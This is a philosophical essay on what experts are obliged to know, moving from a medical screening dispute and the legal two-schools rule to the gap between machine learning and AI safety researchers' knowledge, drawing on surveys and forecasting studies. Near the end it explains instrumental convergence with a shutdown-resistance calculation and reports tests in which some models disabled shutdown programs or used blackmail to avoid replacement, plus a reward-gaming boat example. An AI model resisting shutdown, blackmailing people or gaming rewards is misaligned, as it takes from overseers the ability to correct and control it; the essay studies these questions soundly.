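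The problem arises in this form only if evidence can be false, which philosophers dispute. But denying that it can doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is *true* that a report places the factory on the coast, and that truth could count as evidence. Goldberg can give a better reply by applying his own principle, under which the test is what Rose's belief would be like if she responded *rationally* to the report. She knows that it is a forgery, so a rational response leaves her at 95%. The agency may be entitled to expect her to have read the report without being entitled to expect her to believe it. Matheson can reach the same verdict more quickly, because he holds that only the evidence Rose has can affect her justification.

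This reply depends on Rose's knowing about the forgery. A second agent who has seen the factory but never heard of the report would have more trouble, and one of Benton's examples shows why. You are in the pub with Blake when a friend messages you that Blake is in the park. You already know where he is, and the unread message does not change that, even if you should have read it. If you had only a note from Blake saying he was on his way to the pub, the unread message might well weaken your justification for believing he is there.

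Whether the message defeats your belief therefore depends on whether you already know where Blake is. Benton concludes that philosophers are unlikely to explain why someone lacks knowledge in terms of normative defeat without relying on the idea of knowledge they set out to explain. In most scientific disputes, experts are like the person with the note, because they have studies and other people's summaries but cannot check directly who is right. So if another community expects them to have certain evidence, that evidence may matter even if it turns out to be misleading.

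### Two schools of thought

Suppose a doctor belongs to a college of family doctors that advises against screening healthy fifty-year-olds for a slow-growing cancer. She also belongs to a society of cancer specialists that advises screening all of them. She has read only the college's guideline, so she tells a patient there is no good reason for him to have the test. Two years later, he learns he has advanced cancer.

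Two bodies can give opposed advice while agreeing on the facts. Both might agree that screening 1,000 people prevents two deaths and leads thirty people to have treatment they didn't need, and disagree only about whether the benefit is worth the harm. The doctor could then learn the facts both bodies rely on and let her patient weigh them. But suppose the specialists say the test saves lives and the college says it doesn't. If each expects its members to know that its own claim is true, at least one expects the impossible, because nobody can know something false.

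American courts handle such disagreements with the two-schools-of-thought rule. Papadakos (1992) clarified the rule for Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in *Jones v. Chidester*. In 1979, Dr John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg, using a tourniquet to keep blood away from the area. Jones was left with nerve damage and drop foot. At trial, the two sides' medical experts disagreed about whether Chidester had used the tourniquet acceptably. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not liable merely for choosing a treatment that a "reputable and respected body of medical experts" supports, and the jury found for Chidester.

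The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that the number of professionals who support a treatment matters. For the defence to succeed, a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals in the field must advocate the treatment. They need not be a majority, and the court declined to set a figure, but a small minority is not enough. The doctor has to prove that there are two schools, and the jury decides whether he has. Justice Zappala agreed with the result but thought the judge should decide this. In *Levine v. Rosen*, Zappala explains that the court also considered the rule in a suit over a doctor's failure to diagnose breast cancer.

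*Gala v. Hamilton*, a later Pennsylvania case, gives two reasons for the rule. The rule leaves doctors free to practise legitimate minority treatments, and it spares jurors with little medical knowledge from choosing between acceptable treatments. The second reason does not apply to the doctor in the screening case, who has medical training and whose patient relied on her judgement.

Counting supporters is also a poor way to judge which treatment the evidence supports. In 1985, a doctor who gave antibiotics to ulcer patients would have struggled to find a considerable number of colleagues who advocated the treatment, while one who prescribed only acid-reducing drugs would have had no difficulty. The requirement does, however, stop a doctor from defending a treatment that nobody else supports. Justice McDermott, who also agreed with the result in *Jones*, wanted to prevent an isolated expert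 from setting his own belief against the experience of his profession.

The rule protects a doctor who follows one school "in the exercise of his judgment". If the screening doctor did not know that the specialists recommended the test, she can hardly have used her judgement to choose between the two schools. She might still escape liability, but only because she was lucky that enough doctors agree with the college.

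### Which community should decide?

A relativist could say of the screening case that the doctor should have known about the test's benefits relative to the specialists' expectations but not relative to the college's. *Rethinking Epistemic Relativism* (2019) defends relativism on the more general grounds that it can resolve a tension in how we understand our own epistemic position and help cultivate an important intellectual virtue. Relativism may well make people slower to condemn communities they do not understand. But the screening patient wants to know whether his doctor should have told him about the test, and relativism gives him two answers without establishing which one matters.

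Goldberg holds that people take on obligations by taking on roles, which suggests that a doctor should follow the community she joined. This would give a clear answer if she belonged only to the college, but the doctor in the example joined both bodies, and ranking them by when she joined would be arbitrary. Under this rule, even a doctor with one membership could limit what she should know by choosing an undemanding body, although her patients had no say in the choice.

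Those patients' community could decide what she should know, since they rely on her more than either body does, but the answer might then change from day to day. Suppose she works on Mondays at a practice whose patients trust the college, and on Tuesdays at a clinic whose patients trust the specialists. She would be expected to know on Mondays that the test does not save lives and on Tuesdays that it does. Some of her duties can change with the day, including which tests she has agreed to offer. *The social dimension of responsible belief*, Peels's reply to Goldberg, distinguishes epistemic, moral and professional obligations. The doctor can then have a professional obligation to offer the clinic's test without an epistemic obligation to believe the clinic's reasons for it, but in that case the patients' reliance no longer determines what she should believe.

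Following the more *reliable* body gives the patient what he most needs. If the specialists have good trials and the college has ignored them, the doctor should have known the results. But this is a problem for Goldberg, because what the doctor should have known then depends mostly on which body is better at finding the truth, when it was supposed to depend on expectations. The doctor may also be unable to tell which body is more reliable on this question. Specialists know more about cancer, but most of the people they see have it, while family doctors see more of the healthy people who might have treatment they don't need.

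Finally, the doctor could be required to know about the *dispute* without taking a side. She would have to know that the two bodies disagree, what evidence each relies on and what the disagreement means for her patient. These things can all be true at once, so the contradiction disappears. This also avoids an odd result of Goldberg's limit on justification. Suppose the specialists' evidence would make it 80% probable that the test saves lives, and the college's evidence would make it 20%. If each body's evidence set a separate limit, the doctor could be at most 20% justified in believing that the test saves lives and at most 20% justified in believing that it does not. A more sensible question is what she should believe after reading both sets of evidence together.

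However, knowing about the dispute may not be enough for her to decide whether to offer the test. It is also unclear who expects her to study the dispute, since each body may want its members to learn only its own view. Goldberg would have to rely on patients, who can reasonably expect to be told that experts disagree about a test that might save their lives. Following disputes also takes time, and a doctor who had to study every one would soon be as overloaded as the valve designer.

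The greatest danger is that experts will treat knowing about a dispute as an excuse for ignoring its outcome. In 1995, a doctor should have known more than that some of her colleagues blamed bacteria for ulcers and others blamed stress. A doctor can judge whether a dispute is still open by asking, as the British courts did in *Bolitho*, whether the experts' conclusion is defensible. This is a better test than whether a view has a "considerable number" of supporters, because an industry can recruit supporters. As long as both sides' conclusions are defensible, the doctor need only understand the disagreement and explain it to her patients. Once only one side's conclusion is defensible, she should know which side that is and why.

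By this standard, the screening doctor fell short even if the college turns out to be right, because she did not find out why the specialists thought there was good reason to have the test before telling her patient that there was none. Her belief may also have been unjustified. That depends on whether missing evidence defeats a belief merely because the person should have had it, or only when the evidence counts against the belief. Goldberg stays neutral on this question in *What we owe each other, epistemologically speaking*.

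## What do machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers each treat as basic knowledge?

The screening doctor can find out what her two medical bodies expect of her by reading their guidelines. AI experts also answer to two communities, but it is harder to tell what each of them expects. Machine learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data, such as the language models behind chatbots. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could do severe harm, especially by escaping human control, and how to prevent it. Many people belong to both communities, but safety research has a vocabulary of its own, including these four terms:

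- The *alignment problem* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably.
- *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people.
- *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency that intelligent agents are supposed to have to pursue certain subgoals, such as preserving themselves, whatever their main goals are.
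- *Coherent extrapolated volition* is the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had more time to reflect.

The third idea is the least obvious. A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can't deliver any once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

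### Who knows what

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured how many AI experts know these terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Academics made up 66.3% of the sample, people in industry 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. These percentages exactly fit 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86, so there were probably only eight safety researchers, rather than the ten or so that 9.3% of 111 would give. Most of the safety researchers came from one programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey.

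Respondents rated their familiarity with the four safety concepts and with four concepts from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The two hardest machine learning concepts need some explanation. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from a set of possible models *H*, the model *h* that makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

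minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) over all *h* in *H*,

where *n* is the number of examples and *L* measures how far the model's answer *h*(*xᵢ*) is from the right answer *yᵢ*. A Markov random field is a way of representing many uncertain quantities as a network, in which each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours.

The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of a concept or had *only* heard of it.

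| Concept | Academics | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Markov random fields | 44% | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 26% | 43% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 2% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |

In the abstract, Field mistakenly writes that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Since 63% had at most heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, and an unknown number of the 63% recognised the name.

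The gap between the two vocabularies is real, but machine learning terms aren't always the better known. More academics knew something about the alignment problem than about Markov random fields. Much of machine learning consists of empirical risk minimisation, yet 43% of the whole sample knew little or nothing about it. The figure for academics was only 26%, so well over half of the other respondents must have been unfamiliar with it. Some may have used the method for years without learning its name.

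Some respondents may also accept safety concepts whose names they barely know. Although 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of the idea.

The safety researchers knew the safety concepts better than other respondents, but were slightly less familiar with machine learning, especially Markov random fields. There were only about eight of them, mostly from one fellowship, so these results are very weak evidence about safety researchers in general. Those who work at AI companies, for instance, may know as much machine learning as anyone.

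### Does learning about safety make people worry?

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were less likely to dismiss the risks. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

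The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23. The square of this is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers. Field nevertheless concludes that unfamiliarity is strongly correlated with lower concern, and suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

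Even a strong correlation between knowing AI safety ideas and worrying about AI would not show whether the worried researchers are right. Worried researchers have more reason to read about how AI might resist control than researchers who expect it to remain a tool. People may also pick up a field's opinions along with its vocabulary. Those who know many astrological terms are presumably more inclined than others to believe in astrology. But American stomach specialists in the mid-1990s seem to have known more than family doctors about treating the bacteria that cause ulcers, and more of them prescribed the treatment, correctly. Knowledge of a field's ideas goes with belief in them in both cases, even though astrology is false and the ulcer treatment works.

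The other correlation may exist simply because safety researchers have specialised. A sceptic might use it in the same way, to argue that they worry because they do not understand how AI systems work. But it is hard to see how knowing more about Markov random fields would help anyone decide whether a future system will resist being turned off.

A small experiment within the survey comes closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt about alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out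 chance. If sceptics simply hadn't encountered the arguments before, one might expect the warnings to have moved them more, although five minutes of reading can teach someone only a little of the literature.

### Larger surveys and their critics

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version of the question, and their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

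These researchers' answers complicate Field's explanation of scepticism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This does not contradict Field's results, because thinking about a subject is different from knowing its technical terms, but it suggests that many machine learning researchers see a serious risk without having studied it.

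Other researchers object to how AI Impacts asks its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), says he declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. For some, respondents had to suppose that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher believes. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part but regretted it, and complained that the questions never specified *how* AI would cause extinction.

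The article also points out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI. Grace answers in the FAQ that such funding is easy to find, so there is little incentive to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that she tilted the results, but it doesn't address the possibility that funders affect which questions anyone asks.

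Who chooses to answer a survey can greatly affect its results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of about 50% to a similar question, which was put to the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. AI Impacts has a good defence against the charge of self-selection, because its invitation did not mention risk and its median is still 5% without the respondents who had given the subject even moderate thought.

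The numbers are less reliable. AI Impacts acknowledges that answers often change with the wording of a question. It also cites a study by other researchers in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this effect would hold up more widely. Still, the median might depend that heavily on wording, so it is better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of how large they think it is.

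A still larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London, instead found little concern about an existential threat, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team's complaint that a few powerful people "drowned out" the range of views among researchers. Grace replies that only 4% of those invited responded, compared with 15% for her own survey, and that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. She has an interest in the comparison, but she is right that a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias, although a 15% rate does too.

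Machine learning researchers also disagree about what current methods can achieve. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. In Field's survey, 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026, so these shares may have changed considerably.

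More recent work points to a division within machine learning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that concern about safety is not confined to safety researchers.

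### What researchers expect of one another

These figures all describe what researchers know or believe. Most machine learning researchers know logistic regression, but whether the field has a rule that they should know it depends on what they demand of each other.

University courses offer some evidence of this, since teachers decide what students should learn. Field took the machine learning terms from courses at Stanford, but took the safety terms from two safety literature reviews. A term's appearance in a review shows that researchers have written about it, which is a much weaker sign that they expect other people to know it. This difference may only reflect where Field looked, because there are courses on AI safety too. Courses can also cover material that few graduates need, judging by the figures for Markov random fields.

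Field also ranks the terms and does not treat all four safety concepts as basic. The survey classes the alignment problem as widely known, scalable oversight and instrumental convergence as specific to the field, and coherent extrapolated volition as highly specialised, on a level with Markov random fields. In the abstract, however, Field calls instrumental convergence "a fundamental concept in AI safety".

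Fleisher's test for whether a group accepts a rule is whether its members reproach those who break it. There are signs of reproach on both sides. Field describes a "concerning gap in AI safety literacy" among AI experts, and people don't usually call someone illiterate for lacking optional knowledge. One respondent, asked what was wrong with the assigned reading, accused its author of extrapolating naively from data points and added, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." This respondent expected anyone writing about AI to understand the limits of extrapolation, much as Field expects AI experts to understand instrumental convergence. These two examples illustrate such expectations but can't establish what whole communities accept.

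The two complaints fit a contrast that Field borrows from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an engineering approach to safety start from problems in existing systems, while those who take a philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that today's technology makes implausible. Earlier interviews by Vael Gates, which Field also cites, found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material on AI risk written by other machine learning researchers. They may therefore think much of the safety literature is the wrong kind of work to count as basic knowledge, whether or not they agree with it.

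One statement in Field's survey was about a standard, that technical AI researchers *should* be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of respondents agreed with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 4.71 among safety researchers, 3.95 among academics and 3.71 in industry. So machine learning researchers, or at least those who chose to answer, do expect each other to be concerned about these risks. But they could expect that of a colleague without expecting her to know any of the four concepts. Also, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so some of those who called for concern must have meant a fairly mild kind.

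Leading figures in machine learning have since made stronger demands, though mostly of governments and companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of a real risk that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing that development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reason is close to a view about what people in the field ought to know, but the knowledge concerns a policy problem that people can understand without the vocabulary of safety research.

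AI ethics researchers are a third community, who study harms such as discrimination and privacy violations and have their own idea of what is central. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that AI Impacts had surveyed authors from the "top" AI conferences but left out the top conferences on AI and ethics. An ethicist can complain that both machine learning and safety researchers know too little about how AI already harms people, just as a safety researcher can complain that machine learning experts have never heard of instrumental convergence.

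### Are the safety concepts knowledge at all?

Sceptics can argue that comparing the two vocabularies is unfair. Empirical risk minimisation has an exact definition, and mathematicians have proved conditions under which a model that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones, so people who don't know this are missing an established result. Instrumental convergence, however, is a prediction about systems that mostly do not exist yet, and coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what AI ought to do. According to the sceptics, not knowing these ideas doesn't count as ignorance of facts, because they may turn out not to be facts.

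The prediction also assumes that AIs will have goals of their own, which many AI researchers reject. The parcel robot has a reason to avoid being switched off only if it has a lasting goal, can foresee what would prevent it from achieving that goal, and chooses its actions accordingly. One of Field's respondents denied that language models are like this, because they are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". If that is right, the argument is valid only for agents like the parcel robot and doesn't apply to the systems people are building. In the whole sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

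Some writers who take the risks seriously concede part of this case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of possible dangers, says that nobody has access to an "objective" probability of an AI catastrophe, and lists expert estimates that run from almost zero to 99.9%. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that we do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about what is likely to happen if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. It would be odd to call a field's conclusions basic knowledge when it lacks agreed ways of reaching them.

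Sceptics can also argue that teaching these concepts to every AI expert would favour one set of worries over others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most over the following five years. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. Many AI ethicists resent the attention that extinction receives. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a 2023 editorial in *Nature* reported that they feared talk of doomsday was helping technology firms and weakening efforts at regulation.

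People can understand a hypothesis and the arguments for it without believing it. A sceptic who denies that AI systems have goals has to understand instrumental convergence to explain where it goes wrong. Similarly, the screening doctor could be required to understand the dispute about the test without taking a side. But science contains far more disputed hypotheses than anyone could learn, so there must be some reason for AI experts to learn these ones.

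The reason is stronger for some concepts than for others. Scalable oversight and the alignment problem name practical difficulties, which people can recognise without accepting any theory about the goals of future machines. These difficulties have also become more pressing. Conitzer notes that the most advanced systems can now do research, use tools and work coherently over extended periods, and that AI companies are starting to pursue self-improving AI. Anyone who hands research to such a system needs a way to check work that people may not fully understand, even if the system is only a tool.

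Those abilities also weaken the claim that AI systems are not agents, which was easier to defend when they mostly answered questions. But sceptics can still reasonably call instrumental convergence a hypothesis, because a system that works on a task for days need not have any drive to preserve itself. Their case is strongest against treating coherent extrapolated volition as basic knowledge. An engineer who has never heard of it may have missed an interesting idea in moral philosophy, but she can recognise an unsafe system without it.

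## Which of these expectations bind an AI expert?

An engineer's ignorance of a safety concept may be harmless while she is only writing software, but it can do a lot of harm once other people rely on her opinion about safety. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI companies prove they can shut down any system they allow to work unsupervised, and a committee asks two experts for advice.

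One expert is a machine learning professor who has trained AI systems for twenty years. He says the bill is pointless because people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and he has never encountered the arguments against this view. The other is an AI safety researcher who knows those arguments well but has no idea how companies train their systems. She says next year's systems will resist any attempt to switch them off. Both are sincere, and neither is saying anything their own colleagues would find odd.

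The professor's opinion is common. In Field's survey, 35% of AI experts agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named this belief.

### An argument and some facts

A simple calculation shows what each adviser has missed. Imagine a system that chooses whichever action scores highest, where finishing its task scores 1. Let *g* be its chance of finishing if nobody interferes, *s* the chance that somebody will switch it off first, and *c* the cost of resisting, on the same scale. If the system leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is *g*(1 − *s*). If it resists successfully, its expected score is *g* − *c*. Resisting therefore scores higher whenever

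*g* × *s* > *c*.

The professor has never thought about the left side. A system that is good at its task and likely to be switched off has something to gain by resisting. He has also missed objections that don't depend on systems having goals. Operators may not notice that a system is misbehaving until it has done damage, and a hospital may depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

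The safety researcher understands the left side but not what determines *c*. Companies typically train a language model to predict text, then reward it for responses that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Rewarding the model for stopping when told to could make *c* large, while rewarding it only for finished tasks could leave *c* close to zero. Training also affects whether the system compares outcomes in this way at all. Without knowing this, she can only say that the systems *might* resist.

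The professor lacks an argument and the safety researcher lacks facts, so a critic has to fault them in different ways. The professor has often seen systems that learn from rewards find shortcuts nobody intended, such as a program for a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. That experience already counts against "always". Even Matheson, who thinks that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, can say that the professor's belief doesn't fit his evidence, whatever anyone expected him to know. If everything the safety researcher has read supports her prediction, Matheson can't say the same of her and would have to criticise how she gathered her evidence.

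### What the committee may expect

Goldberg's first condition requires someone with a legitimate expectation, and here the obvious candidates are the committee members. They can't check what the witnesses tell them, and they will base their votes partly on it. In a passage that Benton quotes, Goldberg writes that people who lack evidence they should have had expose their listeners to an extra risk of falsehood. Here the committee members pass that risk on to everyone the law affects.

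The committee members can expect a witness who says "always" to have considered the main reasons for thinking otherwise, even if they have never heard of instrumental convergence themselves. The professor could not have considered those reasons without learning what they are. The members can also expect someone who predicts how AI systems will behave to know what shapes that behaviour. Both advisers therefore meet Goldberg's three conditions, like the scientists who tested a drug for a government agency.

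Neither of them was obliged, as a researcher, to have this knowledge. Suppose the professor studies image compression. If the two communities exchanged expectations overnight, he would still have no use for safety concepts in his research, and she would still have no use for Markov random fields in hers. So the difference in the communities' expectations passes the exchange test for researchers, but it fails for advisers. Both witnesses are answering the same question for the same committee, and a good answer requires the same knowledge whichever field the witness comes from.

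A machine learning researcher who builds systems that run unsupervised for days needs to know how they might escape control, even if she never speaks to a legislator.

The professor could defend himself by citing the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes as saying that AI researchers are usually experts in one subfield, and that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. This is a fair excuse for not knowing the safety literature, but it is also a reason to stay within one's subfield when testifying. The professor could have told the committee that he knows how to build these systems but has not studied whether they could escape control, and suggested someone who has, just as a country doctor may refer a patient whose wound he lacks the skill to treat.

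Goldberg faces a harder problem because committees do not always want careful advice. Members who oppose the bill may have invited the professor because they knew what he would say, and supporters may have chosen the safety researcher for the same reason. If so, the people who rely on the advisers directly have expectations as lax as those of any profession. Goldberg would then have to appeal to the citizens the bill is meant to protect, or to the general moral expectation that people take care when their mistakes could hurt others. What the advisers should have known would therefore depend mostly on a minimum standard that no profession can lower, and that standard depends on what the advice is for.

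### Two challenged communities

Machine learning researchers do not generally expect each other to know the arguments about switching systems off, so they might excuse an adviser who does not know them. It is less clear what safety researchers expect of each other. In a passage Field quotes, Steinhardt describes the philosophical approach as open to abstractions "without knowing many details". But many safety researchers train models themselves, and they would probably be embarrassed by a colleague who testified without knowing how training is done.

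Both communities easily meet Goldberg's first legitimacy condition, since each has conferences, journals and jobs. Machine learning also meets the second, because it has widely acknowledged standards, such as testing a model on examples that were not in its training data. Safety researchers share a vocabulary more than a set of methods, so their community meets the second condition only in part. Whether either community meets the fairness condition is disputed. Critics accuse machine learning researchers of ignoring the harm their products do, and AI safety researchers of drawing attention away from that harm. Even so, it is hardly unfair to expect an adviser to spend a day or two reading.

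Neither community meets the condition that nobody has seriously challenged it. Both face challenges to the propriety of their practices, which Goldberg might say are the only challenges that count. Many AI researchers want to slow or stop the most advanced work, and some AI ethicists distrust talk of extinction. If the condition applies to whole practices, neither community's standards bind anyone. The professor's students could not even expect him to know logistic regression, because people elsewhere object to what his field is building.

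That can't be right, which is another reason to treat a challenge only as evidence that a standard is unreliable or unfair. It also helps to notice which standards the critics don't dispute. The respondent in Field's survey who objected to naive extrapolation was accusing a writer on AI risk of claiming more than the evidence supports. Safety researchers make the same complaint about people who are sure that nothing can go wrong. Both communities inherit from science the standard that claims shouldn't go beyond the evidence, and neither disputes it. The professor's "always" and the safety researcher's "will" both break a rule that their own colleagues accept, even if those colleagues seldom enforce it on their own side.

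### Does knowing the concepts improve judgement?

The reliability condition concerns whether a community's standards make its members' beliefs more reliable. If people who know a field's concepts predict AI better than people who don't, that would be a reason to expect advisers to learn those concepts. Forecasting studies offer some evidence on this question.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of four questions about AI.

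| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on these four questions, but the experts did so by much less. They may not have understood it better, because they were also more hopeful than the superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts there were worse. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected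 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and in AI that bias happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simply assuming that present trends would continue.

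AI experts did better again in more recent scoring. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Even Todd, whose own forecasts were higher than most, expected AI to score only 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

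People with technical knowledge still made large mistakes. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The professor's colleagues know as much as anyone about how to train these systems, yet their estimate was apparently almost thirty years too late.

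*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040, in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. On their scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, close to the experts' starting average of 7.86, while the experts' average rose to 8.06. The superforecasters had moved closer to the experts' view, but nobody will know until 2040 whether that view was right.

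These comparisons give little support to either adviser. They mostly concern how capable AI will become, not whether people will be able to switch it off, and none separates people who know the safety concepts from people who don't. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risks. So even an excellent record of predicting test scores would not show that a witness is right about losing control of AI.

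Tests of AI systems are more relevant. In 2025 and 2026, researchers put models in situations where someone was about to shut them down or replace them. Some models interfered, for instance by disabling the shutdown program, and in some tests they used blackmail. The situations were artificial, and the results varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. The researchers could still switch the models off, so the results don't refute the professor's claim about present systems. But they show that a system may act to prevent people from switching it off, which he had never considered. They also count against the safety researcher's view, because many models did not resist.

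Understanding these results takes both kinds of knowledge. The instrumental convergence argument predicts that a model will protect itself as a means of finishing its task. Someone who has never heard of it may therefore object that the model was only trying to finish its task, without realising that this fits the prediction. A better sceptical explanation is that the model was imitating stories about machines that refuse to die, which are common in training text. Someone who doesn't know how companies train their models is unlikely to think of this. The case for expecting advisers to know both sides' basic concepts therefore rests more on examples like this one than on forecasting scores.

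### Knowing an argument without accepting it

The committee can expect the professor and the safety researcher to know the main arguments for each other's view, which they can do without changing their minds. But nobody is entitled to expect the professor to *believe* that advanced systems will tend to resist being switched off, because competent people reject that conclusion for defensible reasons, including that present models may not have goals. For the same reason, nobody is entitled to expect the safety researcher to believe that AI will remain a tool.

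Such a duty should cover only arguments that bear directly on the advice, that competent people defend with reasons, and that take little time to learn compared with the harm a mistake could do. Without these conditions, an adviser on vaccines would have to master every crank theory about what vaccines secretly contain. The arguments about off switches easily meet them. Coherent extrapolated volition doesn't, since an adviser can assess the bill without a theory of what humanity would ideally want. Most details of machine learning also fall outside the duty. The safety researcher can find out what companies reward their models for without learning about Markov random fields.

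People can also learn an argument only well enough to mock it. If the professor tells the committee that some people have watched too many films about killer robots, he has met the expectation in name only. A reasonable test is whether he could state the argument in a form the safety researcher would accept as her own, and say which premise he rejects.

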